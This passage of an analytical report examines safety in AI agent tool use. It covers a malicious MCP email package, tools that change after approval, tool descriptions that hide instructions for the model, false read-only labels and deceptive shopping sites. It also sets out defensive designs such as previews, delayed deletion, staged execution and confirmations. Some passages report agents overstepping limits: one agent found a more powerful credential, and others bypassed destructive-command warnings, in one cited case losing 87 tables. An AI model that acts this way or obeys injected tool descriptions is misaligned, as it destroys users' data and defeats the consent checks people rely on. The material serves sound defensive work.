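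Unlike the earlier deletion cases, this is a clear example of an undisclosed effect. Suppose a user asks an agent to email an invoice to a customer. The agent calls the tool with the right address and text, the server adds the blind copy, and the tool reports success. If the client asks the user to approve the call first, the user sees only the address and text that the agent supplied. Neither the user nor the agent could find the extra recipient by checking the call more carefully. It would appear afterwards in the email logs, where Koi told users to look.

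Neither Koi nor Postmark reports how many emails were copied. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 a day went to the outside address. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, treated those as 300 organizations, and assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi calls this a guess, and it sells software that detects such packages. Paubox, an email security company, puts total downloads at 1,643. Some of those were presumably of the clean versions, and one team may have downloaded the package several times.

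Koi also describes a trusted developer who turned on his users, and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15 and the malicious version to September 17, and The Hacker News (2025) also gives the second date. If both dates are right, the package was clean for only about two days, and the developer may have planned the change from the start.

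### Tools that change after approval

The postmark-mcp package also shows that approving a tool once is a weak safeguard. Security researchers call a harmful change after approval a "rug pull". *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing tool definitions, explains why clients miss such changes. A developer can alter a server's code without notifying anyone, and a client typically doesn't recheck an approved tool's full definition before each call. If the tool's name stays the same, the user may never be asked to approve it again.

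A client can detect a changed description fairly easily by storing a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, when the user approves the tool and comparing it with the hash of the current description. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, reports that current clients don't alert users when a definition changes. Such alerts would also go off for honest corrections, so users might come to ignore them. For example, a third-party developer would have needed to correct a description when Railway began delaying deletions.

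A change to a tool's code is harder to detect when the description stays the same. If the server runs on the user's computer, the user can keep a version that someone has inspected. Anyone who had stayed on version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would have avoided the blind copies. If the server runs on the developer's computer, the client receives only the description and the results, and both can stay the same while the code changes. *MCP-38* adds that the harmful change may come from other software the server depends on, or build up through updates that each look innocent. If it comes from other software, the tool's developer may be a victim too.

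### Descriptions that give the model instructions

A tool description can affect a model much as an instruction would, so a malicious author can use one to tell the model what to do. For example, a calendar tool's description might explain how to look up a meeting, but also tell the model to pass private information to the tool or to use a different tool in a way the user never asked for. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), which describes a system for tracking threats to MCP, warns that authors can hide such instructions from human reviewers while the model still reads them. The instructions may also be in the descriptions of individual parameters, where a reviewer who reads only the main description would miss them.

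The tool itself may be harmless. The model reads the description before it calls any tool, so instructions in it can affect how the model uses other tools, even if it never calls this one. The calendar tool's "read-only" label could be accurate, but as the Model Context Protocol blog post points out, labels do nothing to make a model resist malicious instructions.

### False "read-only" labels

In a client that trusts every server the user has installed, a false "read-only" label can be worse than no label. Vaughan (2026), in *The Writes Mode*, describes an approval setting that OpenAI's Codex CLI gained in July 2026. In this setting, tools labeled read-only run without interruption, and every other tool triggers a request for approval. The table compares it with two simpler kinds of client, using a tool that deletes files:

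| Label on the deletion tool | Client that never asks | Client that always asks | Codex CLI in "writes" mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Deletes | Asks first | Asks first |
| "Destructive" (true) | Deletes | Asks first | Asks first |
| "Read-only" (false) | Deletes | Asks first | Deletes |

The false label makes a difference only in the last column. Because of it, the user sees nothing and has no chance to notice that a supposed search tool is about to run on a folder it doesn't need to access. The agent can also repeat the call any number of times.

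The setting is still sensible for tools from honest developers. But as more clients ask about unlabeled tools, a false label becomes more valuable to an attacker, because it lets the attacker avoid the question.

A false "idempotent" label could also do harm, because it may lead a client to retry a failed call. If the tool makes payments, the user could pay twice.

### What signing, review and registries can verify

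The usual reply is that users should install only signed tools from a registry that reviews them. This would have helped against postmark-mcp, which relied on people mistaking it for Postmark's own software. A digital signature lets a client check who published a package and whether anyone has altered it since. The impostor couldn't have produced Postmark's signature, and a registry that verified company names would probably have rejected the package. A registry can also stop distributing a tool once someone reports it.

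A developer's signature on a tool doesn't show that the tool's description is true. A developer who publishes a dishonest tool under his own name can sign it like anyone else, and the signature on a malicious update is as valid as the one on the clean version. Signing makes the developer easier to identify afterwards, which should deter some people. It may not deter many, since by Koi's account the developer of postmark-mcp used his real name and had a history of legitimate projects.

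A reviewer can compare a tool's description with its code, but only for the version under review and only if the code is available. The reviewer can't inspect what another company's service does with the data it receives, or confirm that a remote server still runs the approved code. Removing a package from a registry also doesn't remove it from users' machines. Koi warned that existing installations of postmark-mcp would keep copying emails after the developer had deleted the package from npm.

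The Model Context Protocol blog post recommends network controls to prevent data leaks, but these also have to fit the tool. A rule that let postmark-mcp connect only to Postmark would probably not have stopped the blind copies, because Postmark delivered them as ordinary email.

### Websites that hide charges from shopping agents

Signing helps even less against a dishonest online shop, because a shop that adds a hidden charge may be exactly the business it says it is. For an agent that operates a browser, the web page serves as the tool description, and the shop may earn more if the agent misjudges what clicking "Place order" will buy or cost.

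*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) tested five agents on 45 shopping tasks in a simulated store. In one version, an unrequested item, such as a donation, appeared in the cart. In another, the checkout total was 20% too high for the listed prices. When the agents had only a general warning that websites might not be trustworthy, every counted run that reached the manipulated page ended in a violation.

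The researchers then gave the agents specific rules. Before paying, an agent had to check that the cart contained only what the user wanted and that the total matched the listed amounts. If the total looked wrong, it had to stop.

| Agent, with specific rules | Accepted the unrequested item | Accepted the inflated total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 75% |
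| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 26% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 90% |

The rules worked much better for the extra item than for the inflated total, perhaps because the item has its own line in the cart, while the agent has to do arithmetic to notice the wrong total. GPT-5.1 caught more of the errors when the total was 1.5 or 2 times too high. The rules also reduced the share of tasks with an extra item that GPT-5.1 completed from 53% to 9%. It sometimes removed the item and finished the purchase, which is what most users would want. The percentages for Gemini and Qwen are based on few runs because those agents often failed before checkout. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

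A shop can also mislead an agent without stating anything false. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated marketplaces in which every price was accurate and the agent could find it before paying. In each task, exactly one product best matched the user's request. One trick they tested was drip pricing, which shows part of the price late. In an invented example, a user wants the cheapest laptop with 16 GB of memory. The search page lists one laptop at $800 and another at $900, but only the first laptop's product page shows that it costs $950 with 16 GB. An agent that compares only the search results will buy the wrong one.

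At a low reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in all 60 runs when the marketplace used no tricks. It bought the best product in 50 runs with drip pricing alone and in 54 with preselected extras alone. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra bought the drip-priced product in 35 of 60 runs. The agent could always have found the missing fact by opening another page or reading the order carefully, so the failures were partly due to not checking. But the marketplace had arranged the information so that an agent working quickly would miss it.

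People fall for these tricks too. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested agents and 200 people on websites with manipulative designs. Hidden fees, automatically added items and preselected extras worked on people in 55% of tasks and on agents in 50% to 86%, depending on the agent. People did much better against most other tricks, such as false urgency, and fell for 31% of the designs overall. They presumably weren't spending their own money, so they may have been less careful than real shoppers.

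The studies conflict on whether stronger models are safer. In *DECEPTICON*, manipulative designs worked 39% of the time on the smallest version of Qwen2.5-VL and 74% of the time on the largest. In *CAVEAT*, more reasoning raised how often GPT-5.6 Sol made the best purchase from 52% to 90% with all the tricks switched on. The results may differ partly because weak agents often fail before they reach the trap. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported this among six agents. Hidden additions such as an unrequested warranty worked 74% of the time on Skyvern, one of the most capable agents, and never on VisualWebArena, which completed under a third of its tasks even on websites without manipulative designs. *CAVEAT* counts a run without a purchase as a failure, so an agent can't score well by getting stuck.

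That doesn't explain everything, because *DECEPTICON* also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash became easier to manipulate when it was allowed to reason more. In one run, it closed a pop-up advertisement for an air fryer but later treated the advertisement as a sign of quality and bought the product. The models in *CAVEAT* are newer and may use the extra reasoning better.

Li, Epperson and colleagues also tried to make the agents more careful. With all the tricks on, GPT-5.6 Terra bought the best product in 12% of runs. Written advice to search widely and verify before buying raised this to 30%. It rose to 67% when the agent had to write down the user's requirements before browsing and had a tool for checking its evidence before paying. The same setup barely helped the smaller Qwen3.5-27B, which reached only 4%.

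## Interfaces that reveal or limit consequences

An honest developer can make a dangerous tool safer by telling the model the consequences of a call, either in the description or in a preview. The developer can also limit the damage from a call whose consequences the model doesn't know, for example by keeping deleted data for two days. Information helps only if the model acts on it, and many of the agents that researchers have tested did not. Limits also protect users from careless agents, but they take more work to build and usually slow something down.

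The invented tool "delete_volume", whose entire description was "Delete a volume," is a good candidate for both.

### A new description

Suppose the provider keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. The developer could then write this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_volume",
  "description": "Takes a volume offline at once in every environment that uses it. Destroys the volume and all its backups 48 hours later; until then restore_volume brings them back, and afterwards nobody can. Storage charges continue for those 48 hours. Requires a plan_id from preview_volume_deletion.",
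  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "volume_name": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Name shown in the preview"
      },
      "environments": {
        "type": "array",
        "items": { "type": "string" },
        "description": "Every environment listed in the preview"
      },
      "plan_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "ID from the preview, valid for 10 minutes"
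      }
    },
    "required": ["volume_name", "environments", "plan_id"]
  }
}
```

The description now covers recovery, the scope of the deletion and price. A second tool, "preview_volume_deletion", has to provide the facts that differ between volumes.

Adding the extra 41 words takes little effort, but finding out the facts and keeping them correct takes more. A developer who wraps another company's service has to ask that company about its backup policy and revise the description whenever the policy changes.

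The last sentence of the description states a requirement that the server enforces by rejecting any call without a valid plan. An instruction such as "Always ask the user first" would be easier to ignore and might not pass review. Anthropic tells developers who submit tools to its directory to describe what a tool does and not to tell Claude how to behave. But its listed grounds for rejection are narrower, such as instructions unrelated to the tool's function, so a request to confirm a deletion might still be acceptable.

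### What OpenAI and Anthropic require of listed tools

Both companies run directories from which users can add tools to ChatGPT or Claude. Their conditions for a listing give developers a reason to disclose side effects that they might otherwise leave out. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* are the more explicit of the two:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Must explain the tool's purpose and behavior, when to use it, and any relevant limitations or side effects | Must state precisely what the tool does and when to call it, and must match its behavior |
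| Labels | Read-only, destructive and open-world, each set to true or false | A title, plus the read-only or destructive label where it applies |
| Reading and changing data | A separate tool for each operation | Separate tools; one tool that does both fails review |
| Confirmation | Labels don't replace human confirmation of irreversible operations | Read-only tools can run without it; destructive tools always prompt the user |

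Neither company specifically asks developers to disclose price or reach, although both could count as relevant side effects under OpenAI's rule. OpenAI also forbids developers from advertising prices in a plugin's public listing. That ban doesn't cover individual tool descriptions, but a cautious developer might leave prices out of those too.

Under OpenAI's rules, a tool can't be labeled "not destructive" just because its action can be undone. The new "delete_volume" therefore remains destructive, and Claude would still prompt the user before every call. Adding a recovery period makes the tool much safer but doesn't reduce the number of prompts.

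The rule on separate tools addresses the problem of a lookup and a deletion sharing one label. Anthropic rejects a tool that accepts both read-only requests and requests that change something, even if its description explains the difference. This is in tension with the company's general advice to merge related operations into one tool, but a developer can follow both by merging only operations with similar risks.

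Separating dangerous operations into their own tools gives a model more tools to choose from, but it lets a user or client withhold those tools. GitHub has a read-only mode, which about 17% of users enable, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. The server also has to enforce the separation, as with "execute_sql".

These rules apply only to tools in the directories, and review is less thorough than one would expect from the rules. Anthropic scans submissions automatically and lists them by default. Its reviewers test each tool only if Anthropic selects the listing for a "Verified" label. An automated scan could easily miss a description that doesn't mention that backups will be lost.

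Review can also delay corrections. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez reports that a small change to a published tool description didn't show up in ChatGPT. A reply in the forum thread explains that OpenAI stores the reviewed text, so the developer has to submit a new version. Storing the text prevents a dishonest developer from changing the description after approval, but also leaves an outdated description in place until a reviewer approves the new one.

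### A preview of the damage

A dry run with "preview_volume_deletion" could return this:

```json
{
  "plan_id": "plan_5f2",
  "volume_name": "bookings-db",
  "environments": ["staging", "production"],
  "services_that_will_stop": ["booking-site", "payments"],
  "last_write": "40 seconds ago",
  "backups_destroyed_with_it": 14,
  "storage_cost_until_destroyed": "$1.40"
}
```

An agent that believed it was cleaning up a staging volume would learn here that a live booking site depends on that volume. For purchases, the equivalent is a quote, which Trofimov and Novikov list as one way to prevent premature actions.

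A deletion preview works better as a separate tool than as an option on the deletion tool. OpenAI lets developers label a preview tool read-only if it changes nothing, so a client can run it without asking the user. Google Cloud's "dryRun" option is part of a tool labeled destructive, so a cautious client would ask the user before running even a harmless preview.

The plan ID guards against a preview going out of date before the agent acts on it. If another service starts using "bookings-db" after the preview, the server rejects the plan and the agent has to request a new one. Prisma, whose software helps developers manage databases, applies the same principle to migrations, which are sets of changes to a database's structure. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that each migration in Prisma 8 records the database version it starts from, and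 the software won't run it on any other version.

Prisma 8 also limits consent to listed operations. When an agent runs "db update" and the change would destroy data, the command stops and returns the operations responsible. The agent can repeat the command with "-y", which accepts only the operations in the current plan. An older flag, "--accept-data-loss", accepted any data loss that followed.

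Previews take work to build, and the developer has to keep the preview consistent with the real deletion, or it will give false reassurance. Some also need a lot of computing power and storage. For example, Prisma plans a service that copies a whole production database and tries the migration on the copy.

A badly designed preview can cause the damage it should prevent. Earlier versions of Prisma planned migrations using a second, disposable database, which they erased at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. If a developer entered the address of a real database instead, planning a change would erase its contents. Madden links this design to a July 2026 case in which a developer found every production table empty ten minutes into a session with an agent.

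An accurate preview can fail if the agent doesn't act on it. The new "delete_volume" therefore requires the agent to enter the volume's name and environments again, and the server rejects the call if they don't match the plan. This stops an agent that still thinks it is deleting a staging volume and enters only "staging", but it doesn't stop one that mechanically copies both environments.

### Delayed deletion

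Once the server accepts the call, the volume goes offline but the data stays:

```json
{
  "status": "offline; destruction scheduled",
  "volume_name": "bookings-db",
  "destroyed_at": "2026-10-09T14:05:00Z",
  "undo_with": "restore_volume"
}
```

The response has to make the delay clear, which the bare "true" from Railway's API did not.

If the volume goes offline immediately, a mistaken deletion takes down the booking site, but someone will notice within minutes and restore it. If the volume stays online, the mistake causes no outage at first, but it may go unnoticed until the data is gone. For a live database, a short outage is usually better.

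Delaying deletion adds storage costs and frees no disk space until the delay ends, so it wouldn't help an agent whose server is nearly full. It also doesn't suit data that a company must erase at once, such as a leaked password file. A developer might add a "delete immediately" option for these cases, but it should require a permission that agents don't normally have, because an agent short of space would have a strong reason to use it.

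Other actions can have similar delays. An email service could wait a minute before sending. Trofimov and Novikov suggest holds that expire. A hotel might keep a room for an hour, then release it unless the agent confirms. The hold lapses if the agent crashes or fails to follow up, whereas a delayed deletion becomes final if nobody objects.

### Narrow credentials and spending caps

If an agent's credential doesn't permit deletion, a mistaken attempt to delete something will fail. Someone has to work out in advance which permissions a task needs, and an agent with too few will get stuck. The provider also has to offer permissions that are narrow enough. Railway's tokens, for example, couldn't allow an agent to change a domain without also allowing it to delete a volume.

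A narrow credential fails if the agent can find a more powerful one, as the PocketOS agent did. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program with the administrator's password from connecting to the database directly. For databases it hosts, Prisma plans a service that would take a backup and then make the changes for the agent. The agent would hold only a token for requesting changes.

Spending caps also limit consequences. The closest measure in the developer guidance is a rate limit, which OpenAI recommends for expensive tools, but that slows spending without capping the total. At two cents a lookup, an agent limited to ten lookups a minute could spend $288 in a day, while a $5 cap would stop it after 250 lookups. But a cap can interrupt a legitimate job halfway through, and it doesn't prevent a foolish purchase below the limit.

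### Holding actions back until the task is complete

Staged execution extends the idea of delay to a whole task. The agent works through its steps, but the software around it makes the results final only at the end. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, sort actions into three main kinds:

- The software carries out a reversible action, such as a refundable hotel booking, immediately and cancels it if the task fails.
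- It postpones a bufferable action, such as writing a local file, until the end.
- It also holds an irreversible action, such as a confirmation email, until the end. Meanwhile the agent receives a reply that the email is in the queue.

To test this, the researchers ran a workflow 500 times in which something went wrong and the email should not have gone out:

| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
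|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Undo completed steps after a failure | 400 |
| Return to a saved state and try again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly classified | 300 |

The researchers give no separate figure for the misclassified version, but all the other methods delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older techniques also let no unwanted emails through, but they needed 50 and 30 lines of code for the email tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

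The main weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that Atomix can hold back an email only if a developer has classified it as irreversible. Staging protects users when the model lacks information about a call's consequences, but only if the developer has identified them correctly.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) applies staging to shell commands, whose effects no tool description can list in advance. Cordon runs a command on a copy of the user's files and lists everything the command created, changed or deleted. In one test, an agent ran a cleanup command in a folder where it was allowed to work. The command would have deleted more files than a set limit allowed, so Cordon discarded the changes and left the real files intact.

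Cordon stopped the harmful action in all 45 of the researchers' risky workflows. Defenses modeled on existing products stopped it in 14 and detected it only afterwards in another five. However, the researchers used only one model and built the workflows around risks that Cordon was designed to catch, such as an agent reading a secret in one step and sending it out in another. The comparison supports checking a task as a whole, but it doesn't measure how well Cordon would work in an ordinary office.

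Cordon slowed tasks moderately. The average task took 31.4 seconds when Cordon requested and received approvals, compared with 25.6 seconds without it. Copying files takes longer for larger projects. On samples from two standard benchmarks of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

Cordon can't stage effects that it can't observe, so it blocks unsupported tools or only records that they ran. Staging is also unsuitable when the agent needs a real response before it can continue. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent in a negotiation, which has to send an offer to find out how the other side will react. If a task ends with two irreversible actions, the second may fail after the first has gone through, and Mohammadi and colleagues note that software above the tools can't prevent this.

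### Confirmation that names the object and the consequence

A client that asks "Allow delete_volume on vol_8c21?" asks the user to approve something that the user can't judge. A better question would be:

> Delete "bookings-db"? Staging and production both use it, and it will go offline immediately. You can restore it and its 14 backups until Friday at 14:05.

The client can build this question from the preview. Even a client that shows only the tool's name and arguments would display "bookings-db" and "production", because the new definition makes the model enter them. The user's approval should also apply only to this deletion. Cordon ties each approval to a specific action and a limited time.

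Some command-line tools now require AI agents to get the user's consent before running a destructive command. Prisma (2025) introduced such a check in August 2025 for "prisma migrate reset --force", which erases a whole database. The program blocks the command when it detects that certain agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, are running it. According to Prisma, the agent then has to explain the action, warn that it destroys all data, establish whether the database is for development or production, and ask for the user's consent. After that, the agent sets an environment variable (a named value that programs can read) and runs the command again.

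Prisma's check warns the agent just before it acts, which is probably the best time. But the agent sets the variable itself, so it could do so without asking anyone. An agent that the program doesn't recognize avoids the check. The check also applies to every database, even a throwaway one, as Prisma acknowledges, so users will have to approve many harmless resets.

Less than a year later, Madden wrote that the check wasn't enough. Prisma 8 has no reset command. Madden argues that agents bypass warnings that get in the way of their goal, and that older tools made this easy by naming the bypass in the error message. One such message read, "Use --force to run this command without user interaction." In a case Madden cites, a request to change one field in a database led to the loss of 87 tables. Madden is promoting a new version of the company's software and gives no figures for how often agents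 bypassed the check. But removing the command does stop an agent from running it, though it somewhat inconveniences developers who want to start again.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose fixed rules for deciding when to ask. Every tool would have to carry labels for what it can do, whether its data is confidential and how far to trust its output. Software outside the agent would then apply four kinds of rule, which the researchers illustrate with an agent that reschedules meetings:

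| Rule | Example from the calendar agent |
|---|---|
| Block | Never put private event details in an email |
| Require | After changing an event, email every attendee |
| Allow | Send the first such email without asking |
| Ask | Let the user decide whether to include private information |

Under the same scheme, a company could block the deletion of production volumes, let an agent delete temporary volumes it created, and require confirmation before deleting the rest. This would require additional labels, which the proposal permits.

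Doshi and colleagues tested the idea only in a formal model, a mathematical description of the agent and its tools. A program searched every possible sequence of steps up to a certain length and found leaks of private data without the rules but none with them. In a real system, the guarantee would also depend on the labels being accurate. The researchers suggest using tools from trusted vendors or having someone certify the labels.

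### Which mistakes each part would stop

The parts of the redesigned tool cover different mistakes. In the table, "if heeded" means that the necessary information is there but the agent or user has to act on it:

| Mistake | Description | Preview | Server's check of the plan | User's confirmation | 48-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent expects the backups to survive | If heeded | If heeded | No | If heeded | Recoverable |
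| The agent mistakes a production volume for staging | No | If heeded | Yes, if it enters only "staging" | If heeded | Recoverable |
| The agent guesses the wrong volume ID | No | If heeded | Yes, if it enters the intended name | If heeded | Recoverable |
| A live service starts using the volume after the preview | No | No | Yes | No | Recoverable |
| The agent ignores an instruction not to delete anything | No | No | No | If heeded | Recoverable |
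| The volume holds records that nobody needs until next month | No | Possibly misleading | No | If the user recognizes the name | Probably too late |

In the last row, the preview might make deletion more likely, because a volume that nobody has written to for months looks abandoned. The records would survive only if a user remembered what the volume contains or a backup existed elsewhere.

"Recoverable" assumes that someone notices in time. It also doesn't undo the outage or any orders the shop lost during it.

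The PocketOS agent would have bypassed the new description, because it sent its request to Railway from a command line. The plan check and the delay would still have applied if Railway had built them into its own service, because a safeguard there covers every route to the data, not only requests made through an MCP tool.

### Context, habit and carelessness

Describing side effects better would add little to the model's context. The new text for "delete_volume" adds perhaps 60 tokens. If 21% of tools are irreversible, as in Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings, giving each one a similar description would add about 1,300 tokens per 100 tools. By comparison, Wang cites an estimate from Anthropic that the definitions from a typical set of several servers take up about 55,000 tokens before the agent starts work. Clients can save more than the descriptions add by loading definitions only when the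 agent needs them. In Wang's tests, this saved about 4,000 tokens without making the agents much worse at finding the right tool.

The expanded descriptions that Hasan and colleagues tested also made agents take more steps. It therefore makes sense to limit the description to facts that hold for every volume and leave the rest to the preview, which uses context only when an agent is considering a deletion.

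A second objection is that users approve prompts by habit. Doshi and colleagues accept this and cite earlier research on security fatigue, so their rules reserve questions for calls that could cause a real loss. A specific question should also be easier to take seriously than a generic one, but the studies here don't test that. The approvals in the Cordon experiment followed preset policies, such as approving everything, so they can't show whether people would have read the prompts. Delayed deletion has the advantage of not depending on anyone's attention at the moment of the call.

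The third objection is that safe defaults invite carelessness, and some evidence supports it. In Li's experiment, GPT-6 Sol consulted the operator less often when it knew that software was checking its repeated writes. An agent that reads "restore_volume brings them back" might likewise delete more freely.

How much this matters depends on how often people notice mistakes in time. Take the earlier example of a volume whose loss would cost 300 hours of work, and suppose that people catch 95% of mistaken deletions within 48 hours and that each restoration takes an hour. The average loss per mistaken deletion is then

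$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 300 = 15.95 \text{ hours}$$

The delay would do more harm than good only if agents made about 19 times as many mistakes, or twice as many if people caught only half of them. The agent still has good reason to check first. The check takes three minutes, and with a 2% chance that the volume holds shared data, skipping it would lose about 19 minutes on average, even with the delay.

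### Who can supply each remedy

The tool's author can supply most of these remedies, but some need the client's maker as well:

| Remedy | Tool's author | Client's maker | Model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller description | Writes it | Passes it on to the model | Trains the model to heed it |
| Dry run | Builds it | Can insist on one before a deletion | Trains the model to use it |
| Separate tools | Splits them | Can withhold the dangerous ones | – |
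| Delayed deletion | Builds it, if the author controls the service | Can hold a request before sending it | – |
| Narrow credentials | Offers limited permissions | Keeps other credentials out of the agent's reach | – |
| Spending cap | Limits calls or charges | Counts spending across tools | – |
| Staged execution | Declares which effects are reversible | Runs the staging software | – |
| Specific confirmation | Supplies the name and consequence | Asks the user | Trains the model to ask in its own words |

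A tool author who wraps another company's service can't make that company keep deleted data. The author's server could hold each deletion request for 48 hours before passing it on, but the server would have to keep running, and requests that reach the company by another route would still take effect immediately.

The client's maker is the only party in the table who can see all the tools in a session. A spending cap on one restaurant service doesn't stop an agent from spending more on another, but the client can total the charges if the tools report them.

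The model's developer has the least control over any particular tool but can influence how the model uses all of them, including those whose makers have done nothing to reveal or limit consequences. OpenAI's models scored better at avoiding destructive actions after the company trained them to do so. Such training makes mistakes less common but doesn't make a deleted volume recoverable.
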